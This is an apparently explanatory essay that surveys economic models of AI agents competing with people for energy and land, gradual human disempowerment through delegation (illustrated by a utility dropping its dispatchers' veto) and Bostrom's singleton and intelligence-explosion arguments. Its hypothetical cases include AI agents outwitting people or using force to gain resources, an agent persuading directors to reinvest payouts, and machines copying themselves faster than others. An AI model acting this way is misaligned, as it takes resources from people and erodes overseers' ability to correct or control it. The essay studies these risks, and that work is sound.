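Output is highest in the row without people, where machines produce only for one another. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs people to buy its products. If Korinek is right, falling human incomes would not by themselves stop a machine economy from growing.

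### What decides the division

Korinek treats a position on the frontier as a measure of command over resources. Within a system of property rights, that position depends on what AI agents own at the start and how quickly they accumulate more. They might accumulate faster than people because they are more productive or more patient. Outside that system, AI agents might gain resources by outwitting people or using force.

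Korinek also mentions "agency rents", the extra income that a sufficiently intelligent machine might keep. An agent managing a company's batteries, for example, might persuade the directors to reinvest money they would otherwise pay to shareholders.

If machine productivity keeps growing, Korinek's long-run result is that the wage for human labour and the number of people both fall towards zero. There are three exceptions:

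- People stay at the human maximum, which requires that AI agents have no property rights of their own.
- AI agents have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make the goods that people consume.
- Human labour is essential for making something that AI agents can't do without.

The second exception is hard to satisfy because people and machines both need energy. The third holds only while AI agents depend on human workers.

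The long-run result is a modern version of an argument by Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that population tends to grow until there is barely enough for each person to live on. Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz developed it in a paper with two scenarios, which the Darden School of Business summarises. In one, wealthy people buy technology that makes them far more intelligent than everyone else. In the other, superintelligent machines separate themselves from humanity. In both, the more productive group takes a growing share of scarce resources until most people have too little to live on. Because the winners in the first scenario are people, human inequality alone could cause the same shortage of energy.

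Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to seem beneficial at first, because it makes many goods cheaper and much of what it needs, such as silicon, is of little interest to people. They expect the pressure on land and energy to come later. The human population could then fall even without starvation, since many people might decide that they could not afford to raise children.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, estimated that machines absorbed $3.6 trillion in the United States in mid-2018, or 18% of gross domestic product, compared with 68% for human consumption. The machine figure is national investment, which includes every factory that people chose to build for their own profit, so it is not evidence that machines control anything.

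Machine populations might not grow as smoothly as Korinek's model suggests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that copies of an AI system share a model and infrastructure, so one failure can affect all of them. For example, a system whose copies doubled every year for three years and fell by 90% in the fourth would end with fewer copies than it started with, and a system that grew by 10% every year would overtake it. People can also cause such losses by shutting copies down, which would favour AI systems that gave them less reason to do so.

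### Hardware, software and whatever is scarce

The Polish economist Jakub Growiec starts from physics instead of population. In *Hardware and software*, written with Julia Jabłońska and Aleksandra Parteka, and again in a talk, Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, argues that all production consists of physical action, which uses energy, guided by instructions, which are information:

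Output = F(X, S)

X is *hardware*, which includes human muscle, ordinary machines, computers and robots. S is *software*, which includes human thought as well as computer programs. Written out in full, the formula is

Output = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

N is the number of people and K is the stock of machines, of which a fraction χ are computers and robots. ζ is the physical work each person does, h is each person's skill, ψ is the skill of the computers' programs, and A is the stock of technical knowledge. The plus signs mean that machines can replace people's physical work and programs can replace their thinking. But hardware and software can't replace each other, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

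Income therefore goes disproportionately to whichever of hardware and software is scarcer. Suppose, in an extreme case, that each unit of output requires one unit of hardware and one of software. An economy with 10 units of hardware and 100 of software then produces 10 units of output. More software would add nothing, but another unit of hardware would add one unit of output, so its owner could charge almost the full value of that output.

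Growiec uses this principle to interpret economic history. Before industrialisation, physical labour was scarce and received most of the income. In the early factories, most income went to the owners of machines, and later to skilled workers, because the machines could not run without human thinking. Automation shifts income to software, including AI. Once AI can do all the thinking, human work becomes irrelevant, and income moves back to hardware, this time to computers and robots. Growiec expects human labour's share of income to fall towards zero.

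This last step depends on full automation. If some essential thinking always requires people, human thought remains the bottleneck, and people continue to earn a large share of the income by supplying it.

This model includes energy in hardware and gives it no separate symbol. If chips and robots became plentiful but electricity did not, Growiec's principle implies that income would shift again, to whoever controlled the electricity.

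### Whether energy is really fixed

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume there is enough energy to keep growth going. They acknowledge that energy supplies, electric grids and cooling could slow the growth of AI, but expect enough investment to overcome some of these limits. Korinek's Malthusian case, by contrast, assumes that a factor of production is in fixed supply.

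If Korinek's assumption is right, people could lose most of their energy even if every AI agent obeyed the law and nobody intended any harm. Under Growiec and Prettner's assumption, the price of energy need not rise and people's supply need not shrink, but people could still lose control of that supply. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, and they expect conflict between people and AI over energy and raw materials. An AI system could decide that people should get no energy even if the economy had enough for growth.

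In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) is less certain that the supply of energy is fixed, and lists the resources that might become relatively more valuable as land, raw materials "and perhaps energy". Whether the supply is fixed probably depends on the period. The number of power stations and grid connections hardly changes over a few months, but people and machines can build many more over decades. Solar farms would still need land, which is limited.

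Demand could also grow quickly. Growiec and Prettner expect economic growth to approach the growth rate of computing power, which has historically been 20% to 30% a year. At that rate, computing power would increase tenfold in about 9 to 13 years. If each computation still used the same amount of energy, energy supply would have to grow just as fast to keep the price down, as in the last row of the bidding example. More efficient chips would reduce the additional supply needed.

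The economist Philip Trammell shows how much wages depend on the assumption. In the formulas below, K is machines, L is human labour, and A and B are their respective productivities. The wages come from setting B and L to 1 and raising AK from 0 to 99.

| Output | What it represents | Wage without machines | Wage with many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√(AK) + √(BL))² | Machines can do everything, but people still add something different | 1 | About 11 |
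| AK + BL | Machines are perfect substitutes for people, and nothing else is scarce | 1 | 1 |
| √(AK + BL) | Machines are perfect substitutes, and something else is scarce | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Machines can run the economy alone in all three cases, but wages fall only in the last. Trammell disagrees with the common expectation that nobody will pay people a decent wage if a robot can do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that the kilowatt-hour would then be worth a great deal, and that the owners of power stations could grow rich without making workers poorer. Workers do become poorer if robots crowd them out of something scarce, such as natural resources. Trammell thinks this effect is weak for now, because only a small share of output goes to paying for natural resources.

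Wages can also fall even when natural resources are not scarce. Trammell describes an economy with two sectors, one in which machines work alone and one in which they help people. As the machines that work alone improve, investors move their money into that sector and leave people with fewer tools. In energy terms, a company might build a power station to supply a robot factory instead of a workshop because the factory paid better.

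### What a wage would buy

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all valuable work with computing power. In the model, a person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Total computing power keeps growing but the amount needed to replace everyone does not, so labour's share of income falls to zero.

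Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. They would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently, moving them could not increase total output, so they must already produce and earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

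Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs another finite resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. If the zone's workshops had to pay ten times the old price for energy, the workers could not recreate their old standard of living. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AGI would also help increase the supply of land and energy.

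For physical work, Restrepo treats computing power and energy as a single bundle. Suppose a robot could do a ten-hour day's work on 2 kilowatt-hours and cost almost nothing apart from its electricity. In this model, a worker's daily wage could then buy no more than 2 kilowatt-hours, less than the 2.4 that a human body uses in a day. A higher electricity price would raise this limit in money but not in energy, and a more efficient robot would lower it.

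A limit on energy could also help workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, finds that labour's share of income settles above zero if computing power stops growing, or if machines can never do some of the physical work. For example, if computing power levelled off at nine times what it would take to replace all human workers, labour could keep as much as a tenth of all income. So a fixed energy supply would make it harder for AI to replace all workers, though it would also raise the price people pay for energy.

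*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines how labour income changes as automation nears completion. The result depends partly on whether AI makes people productive enough in the remaining tasks to offset the shrinking share of tasks that need them. For example, if that share fell from 10% to 1%, people's contribution to each remaining task would have to rise about tenfold to offset the loss, all else being equal.

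### When cheaper goods make energy dearer

Even when the supply of something is fixed, automation doesn't always raise its price. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a fixed good and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or use to make the automated good. The total income from owning the fixed good is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

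Here p is the price of the fixed good and S is its supply. M is the total amount of the basic resource, q is the unit cost of the automated good, and X is the quantity produced. β and γ measure how much buyers want the fixed good and the basic resource.

As automation improves, the price of the automated good, q, falls, but people may buy more of it, so total spending on it, qX, can rise or fall. If spending falls, buyers have more left to bid for the fixed good, and its price rises. If cheaper AI services lead them to buy so many more that spending rises, the price of the fixed good falls. In Song's model, therefore, AI does not necessarily drive up the price of every scarce resource.

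Energy is an input to AI services, whereas the fixed good in this model is not an input to the automated one, so growth in AI services could raise the price of energy directly. In a separate version of the model, Song treats computing power as an input and finds that its owners' income depends on how it limits output. If demand for the automated good is fixed and better technology gets more out of each computer, the income from owning computers can shrink to almost nothing, even though nobody can build more of them. If computing capacity puts a hard limit on output and buyers still want more, the owners keep a large income. The same distinction should apply to energy, so owning power stations would be less valuable if efficiency improved faster than demand grew.

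### If people own the machines

The main reply to all these models is that people own the machines, land and power stations, so they would still earn income from these assets even if nobody hired them. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan describes a world in 2100 in which AI does basically all the work and people live off the land and companies they own. Restrepo similarly says of land and other scarce resources that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Trammell expects most people's income eventually to come from investments or redistribution.

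Korinek's own model partly supports this reply. At the human maximum, people receive everything except the machines' upkeep. Ownership also distinguishes people from horses, Korinek's example of a population that lived alongside people for centuries until tractors made it useless on farms. Horses owned no pasture and had no claim on the tractors' output.

The reply is weaker as a prediction about any particular person, because income that goes to "people" could go to a few of them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings when AGI arrives might be unable to support themselves afterwards. For someone without land, shares or a paid job, it makes little difference whether the energy went to an AI agent or to the owner of one. Landowners and people without land also fared differently in earlier economic upheavals.

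People could also sell their energy assets to AI agents. Korinek names patience as one reason AI agents might accumulate faster than people. If people sold 2% of their remaining assets each year and spent the proceeds, they would have half left after about 34 years and 13% after a century. Each sale might benefit the seller, but the seller's grandchildren would inherit fewer assets and have to buy energy from agents that no longer needed their money.

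Song's model gives a way to estimate the effect. A buyer's share of the fixed good is

u = (1 − δ)μ + δε

where ε is the buyer's share of ownership of the fixed good, μ is the buyer's share of all other purchasing power, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly buyers want the fixed good relative to the basic resource. Suppose δ is 1/2 and the fixed good is energy. If people have only 10% of other purchasing power but own all the energy, they end up using 55% of it. If they had already sold half their energy assets and spent the money, they would use 30%. If they had sold everything, they would use 5%.

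Legal owners may also receive less income than their title suggests. Shareholders have very limited control over the largest technology companies, which Korinek regards as forerunners of autonomous AI. If a company's agents reinvested every dollar in new data centres, its shareholders could become rich on paper while the machines used the electricity. The shareholders would receive the income only if they could make the company pay it out.

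Markets could fail even if all property rights were secure. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant machines" tend to copy themselves faster than the rest. If buyers can't tell them apart from ordinary machines, prices fail to direct resources where they are needed. The danger here comes from owners who keep paying for machines without knowing what they produce.

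In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that economists modelling a world with AGI often change a few numbers but leave the basic structure alone. That structure includes secure property. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives a reason to doubt that property would stay secure for everyone, since AI that replaces labour reduces society's incentive to care about people. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work or taxes might not defend their claim to a power station against an agent or company that could make better use of it.

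So the reply succeeds only if people keep their property, receive the income from it and have someone to enforce their rights. The economic models mostly assume enforcement, and the evidence on it has to come from politics and history.

### Korinek's three policy options

Korinek locates the danger in the scarcity of factors that nobody can reproduce, and proposes three responses.

The first is a regular subsistence income for everyone. Better technology might lower its cost by making the things people need cheaper. But a fixed sum would not protect people from a rising energy price, so the payments would have to change with that price. In the bidding example, with AI agents spending 900 on a fixed supply of 100, people would have to spend about 9,000 to get their original 91 units. The government could get them those units for less money by taxing the AI agents and giving the revenue to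 people, but it would have to take 809 of the agents' 900.

Korinek's second option is a "human reservation", property that only people may hold. For example, a government could set aside 91 of the 100 units of energy for people. If AI agents still had 900 to spend, they would bid the price of the remaining nine units up to about 100 each. Anyone with a reserved unit could then make a large profit by selling it to an AI agent, so such sales would have to be banned. The ban would protect future generations at the expense of present owners, who would probably look for ways around it.

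In Song's model, cash leaves each person at least as well off as goods that cost the same, because people can buy what they prefer. But providing the goods directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum. A reserved supply of energy is therefore easier to justify if the aim is to ensure that nobody goes without heat or food than if the aim is to make people as satisfied as possible.

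The third option is to steer technological progress. In work with Stiglitz, Korinek favours innovations that increase demand for human labour, such as intelligent assistants that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Governments could apply the same idea to energy by speeding up the development of power generation and more efficient chips, which would make energy, the fixed factor, less scarce. This would help people even if they never regained their share of the total, as the last row of the bidding example shows.

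Restrepo suggests another form of public ownership, in which society treats computing power as a common resource, like land, and shares the income from it widely. If energy became the scarcer of the two, the same argument would apply to power stations. Like the subsistence income and the reservation, this would require a government that could still tax or refuse the agents and companies that wanted the energy.

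## How people might hand over control through many small decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments could lose first the will and then the ability to protect people, and that companies could stop serving people, without anyone deciding on this outcome. In their account, each organisation gives AI a little more to do because AI does it better or more cheaply, until people have little say over anything, including energy. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, deceiving anyone or plotting with other systems.

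### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what companies make. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product goes to labour, a share that has hardly moved in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order.

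If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and provided the state's security, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people. Votes would lose force, and so would strikes, because machines could replace the workers the next day. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

They make a similar claim about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and spread ideas themselves. One early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models later imitated Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and a single chatbot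 is weak evidence for a claim about culture as a whole.

Governments can restrain companies, and public opinion can restrain both, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. For example, a company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would stop it from replacing more.

Protecting people in one area can also make them vulnerable in another. Korinek's subsistence income, for example, would make people depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

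Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be rich but can no longer direct the economy or the state. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for energy.

### The pressure to keep up

Growiec and Prettner give an economic reason why people might hand decisions to AI even if they dislike doing so. People let AI make decisions to cut costs and gain market share, and anyone who would rather keep some discretion may have to give it up to compete with them. Because people decide slowly, keeping them in every process would also hold back growth, and anyone willing to remove them could profit. They therefore doubt that restraint would last. They treat an AI takeover of decision-making as irreversible, because AI's abilities grow so much faster than people's. They suspect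 the pressure to hand over decisions is strongest in war, where waiting for a person to decide slows the response.

If automating decisions helps companies grow, the size of that advantage affects how quickly they would displace companies that keep people in charge. Suppose two companies start out equal. One keeps people in charge and grows by 5% a year, while the other automates its decisions and grows by 8%. The first would still have 36% of their combined business after 20 years and 20% after 50, so people would have decades to respond. If the automated company grew by 30% a year, the other would be down to about 1% after 20 years, and people would have much less time.

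The argument also depends on there being rivals and no rule that binds them all. A utility with a local monopoly could keep its human staff as long as its regulator let it pass the cost on to customers. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that skills can decline before any rival appears, because companies and students stop investing in work they expect AI to take over.

### A utility that stops deciding

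Suppose a utility owns 40 power stations and batteries and trades electricity with its neighbours at prices that change every few minutes. Its 30 dispatchers decide which plants run. Real grid companies already use AI for parts of this work.

A utility buys an AI agent that recommends a schedule and saves 3% on fuel. The dispatchers still give every order, so the utility could ignore the agent and lose only the saving. But the advice is nearly always good, so after a year the dispatchers accept 99% of it and rarely work out a schedule themselves.

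*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure of what a person loses by taking an AI's advice:

Dis_t = V_alone − E[V_t]

V_alone is what the person could have achieved at the start with no adviser. E[V_t] is what the person can expect to achieve at time t with an adviser, judged by their original goals. If the dispatchers' schedules were worth 100 before they had the agent and are worth 103 with it, the index is −3, which means they have gained. The paper separately considers what people can still secure by their own choices. For the dispatchers, that could fall from 100 to 80 as they got out of practice, and nobody would notice while the agent was working.

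Next, the utility lets the agent send orders directly to the plants. A dispatcher has two minutes to veto each one. If the agent sends 900 orders an hour and a proper check takes the full two minutes, the five people on a shift can check one order in six. Dispatchers have to explain the cost of vetoing a good order, but nobody has to explain letting an order through. The utility could still return to human scheduling if every shift included people who could do it, but recent recruits have never scheduled the plants themselves.

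Meanwhile, neighbouring utilities have let their agents trade within seconds. Because of its two-minute delay, the utility now misses the best prices, and according to its records, most vetoes made things worse. It drops the veto and keeps four of its 30 dispatchers. Later it buys batteries that need new instructions every second, which no team of people could provide.

| Arrangement | What going back would take | Cost of going back |
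|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | Ignoring the advice | The 3% fuel saving |
| The agent acts and people can veto | Enough people on each shift who can still schedule by hand | The saving, more wages and some weeks of practice |
| The agent acts alone | New dispatchers and perhaps different equipment | About two years, higher bills and a risk of blackouts |
| Agents act alone at every utility | Training with few teachers left, and rules that bind all utilities at once | Many years and a national political effort |

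The biggest change is in the last row. A single utility that regretted dropping the veto could hire dispatchers from its neighbours, but not if the neighbours had let theirs go too.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, worries more about human work being redesigned around AI agents than about a rebellion. Skorburg thinks that agents are currently too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but that most ways of making them reliable involve this kind of redesign.

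*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence. Institutions come to see human judgment as an expensive delay and delegate more, people lose the ability to judge, and eventually they can't contest anything. The utility example supports every step except the last, because going back becomes very expensive but not impossible. Dependence on AI does not prove permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki say requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

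The utility could also stay able to return to human control by having dispatchers run the plants by hand one day a month. This would give up about a thirtieth of the saving, or 0.1% of its fuel costs. The utility would also have to keep enough staff, and equipment that people could operate. A company losing business to cheaper rivals would be tempted to cut all of this.

It is not obvious who has gained control by the end. If the agent still obeys the directors, they may have more than before, because it might cut off a district for voting the wrong way when the thirty dispatchers might have refused. Kulveit and colleagues expect this obedience to appeal to governments, because AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience.

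### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks whether people must lose power when AI gains it. If someone gains illegitimate power over you, you have lost power by definition. But someone can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while the patients become healthy. Instrumental convergence concerns the power to do things, so it does not by itself show that people would lose any. The utility's customers may be able to do more than before because their electricity is now cheaper.

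Bales describes three ways people could still lose. AI could *dominate* them by wrongly controlling what they do. It could *incapacitate* them, leaving them unable to build good lives, for instance by taking the resources they need. Or it could *disenfranchise* humanity, so that people had no influence over the direction of civilisation. The last could happen without the other two. If AI systems controlled most of the galaxy's resources but left Earth's to people, people could live well and still have no say in most of what happened. Relative disempowerment is close to this. The utility's customers, for example, might have reliable power but no way to change who gets cut off in a shortage.

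Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems have goals of enormous scope and are far more capable than people, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. However, Bales is writing about AI that actively seizes power, and sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together take what people need. Kulveit and colleagues worry about something much closer to that possibility, so Bales's doubts about vast goals do little to weaken their argument.

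Some critics think losing control might be good. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people are selfish and often incompetent, and it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that shared their aims. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's online post about the paper, compares humanity's position to that of the aristocracy, whose decline during the industrial revolution few people regret. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same decline as a warning that owning capital may not be enough to keep power. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, so the good outcome is weak evidence that losing power to machines would also turn out well.

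### Whether people would refuse

Owners, voters and regulators could stop the utility at any point. The economist Tyler Cowen made a related objection, that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that many owners will choose to let their systems run unsupervised because it is more efficient. Mowshowitz also doubts that human oversight would achieve much if the overseers couldn't understand the decisions and knew they could lose their jobs for arguing.

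Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money such a law costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without one may gain an advantage. This is less of a worry for electricity than for software. A power station can't move abroad, and a regulator could impose the same two-minute veto on every utility in a region, so that none lost business to a faster neighbour. Texas already requires data centres to accept disconnection when power runs short. Still, factories and data centres might move to places where electricity was cheaper.

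Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811–12, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, so these cases are evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they would succeed.

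Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. Uneven adoption could still lead to open conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced. In the utility's case, shareholders and customers with low bills would have reasons to defend the agent, though their support might not outlast a long blackout.

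*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they emerged, and guesses that they are ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Waiting is reasonable if people would notice the trouble while it is still easy to go back, but the dispatchers' loss of skill would not show up in electricity bills.

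### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In their view, existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Running a control room is a good example, since a regulator would probably want years of evidence before letting a utility drop the veto.

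Scheduling power plants could still be among the earlier safety-critical tasks that people hand over to AI, because AI is stronger at work whose results are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see this advantage growing. A utility can check fuel costs and grid frequency continuously, but it can't as easily check whether it chose the right valley for a power line.

Slow change can also be hard to reverse. If the utility took 30 years to go from taking an AI's advice to having no veto over its decisions, most of the people who had scheduled its plants by hand would have retired. The extra time would help only if people used it to preserve skills and reform institutions, and Kapoor and colleagues do want institutional reform.

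Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi question both how quickly AI could take over bureaucracy and whether it would ever do so completely. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments would still need officials, and those officials could refuse orders.

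### Attempts to measure it

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its share of gross domestic product. They also suggest measuring how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, and suggests studies that follow systems over time.

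The first large-scale measurements are of individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over a decision that depended on personal values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

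In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users sending ratings may have changed. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. This fits the idea that people hand over decisions willingly, but chat records can't show whether a company or government has become less responsive to people.

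Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost nothing that matters to them. But the dispatchers need their skill to tell when to refuse the agent's orders.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found that employees were moving into supervisory roles. The utility's dispatchers also became supervisors when they were given a veto. The key question is whether such supervisors can and do overrule the AI. Useful figures from a real utility would include how often people changed the agent's orders and how long it had been since they last ran the plants without it.

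### What would count against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with economic growth, so prosperity would not be evidence against their argument. This is a weakness, because ordinary economic statistics can't refute the argument.

Comparing companies would be a better test. If utilities that kept a human veto did as well over ten years as rivals that dropped it, competitive pressure would be weaker than Growiec and Prettner suppose. If a regulator ordered utilities to restore the veto and they did so at modest cost, there would be less reason to think the change is irreversible.

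The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is harder to test. Governments go on supporting pensioners after they stop working, but pensioners vote and today's workers expect to become pensioners, so this is not a clear counterexample. A clean test would need an institution that did not rely on people at all, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen one.

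## From many AI agents to one: the singleton

If people hand control of energy to AI through many small decisions, it will go to many systems working for different utilities, companies and governments. Control could stay divided among those systems or end up with one of them. Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

### What counts as a singleton

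A singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

A singleton could let others own and run every power station, as long as it could overrule them and stop anyone from gathering enough energy and weapons to resist it.

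Bostrom counts shared values and moral codes as possible singletons, along with dictatorships, world republics and superintelligent machines. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together form an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. A moral code could do the same if it told its followers to favour one another and they could detect and punish violations, because outsiders would then have a reason to adopt it. A singleton could contain many groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. People living under a machine singleton might hardly notice it, since it might do nothing more than guarantee their security. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word more narrowly, for one superintelligent AI that dominates the planet.

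All these forms can solve problems that rival powers create for one another. Two governments might both prefer fewer weapons but keep building them because neither trusts the other to stop. A singleton could end that arms race. It could also prevent a race to settle space that would waste resources nobody owned, or stop one group from using a technological lead to take most resources for itself. Bostrom thinks it could also steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody would want.

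The main danger is that the singleton might be bad. A badly run country falls behind its neighbours. Other countries may invade it, its people may leave, and better-run societies may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no other countries. Bostrom adds that a singleton might need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that creating one by force could be costly and dangerous. With good enough surveillance and control over people's minds, a singleton might also last forever.

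### The argument from history

Bostrom argues from history that human organisation keeps growing in scale. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and countries have since formed regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues long enough, it ends in a singleton. Catastrophes might speed it up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might help too, while cryptography could make centralised control harder.

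The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. International organisations have multiplied, but so have independent states. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. It also can't overrule its strongest members, which a singleton could do. The history so far is also consistent with a world that settles permanently into three or four large blocs.

Bostrom's point about permanence supports the hypothesis better. If a singleton could last forever, even a small chance of one forming each year would add up. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of one forming within a thousand years would be 63%. But the yearly chance might change, and the singleton might not be an AI.

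### Pulling ahead through self-improvement

An AI might improve itself enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all its rivals. The idea of self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion".

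The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended an extreme version in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, Yudkowsky thought one AI would probably become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. It could then quickly make advances that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. With that technology, it might build its own power stations instead of buying them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a slower version, in which AI drives a century of technological progress within a few years.

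Hanson expected progress to be more widely shared. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the best ones secret. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thinks this was because most tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large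 community of builders and users.

Hanson lists conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. The lead is smaller if competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or depend on one another for supplies, or if antitrust law restrains them. It is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to grab a resource can keep it with little effort. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the rise of farming and industry had far less lopsided results, mainly, he argues, because information leaked more easily by then.

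Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools made people more productive but did not redesign their brains, which remained a bottleneck. An AI that improved its own ability to do AI research would not have that bottleneck, though it would still need chips and electricity.

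### One program on every computer

Growiec and Prettner expect AI to centralise decisions because software is easy to copy. A company can copy a program perfectly at no cost, which it can't do with a talented engineer's brain, so one master program could run on all available hardware. Even if several advanced AI systems appeared at once, Growiec and Prettner expect small differences between them to compound as each used its computing power to improve itself, and one might eventually dominate the others. They think a lasting balance among several AI systems would also be bad for people's influence and access to resources.

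Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

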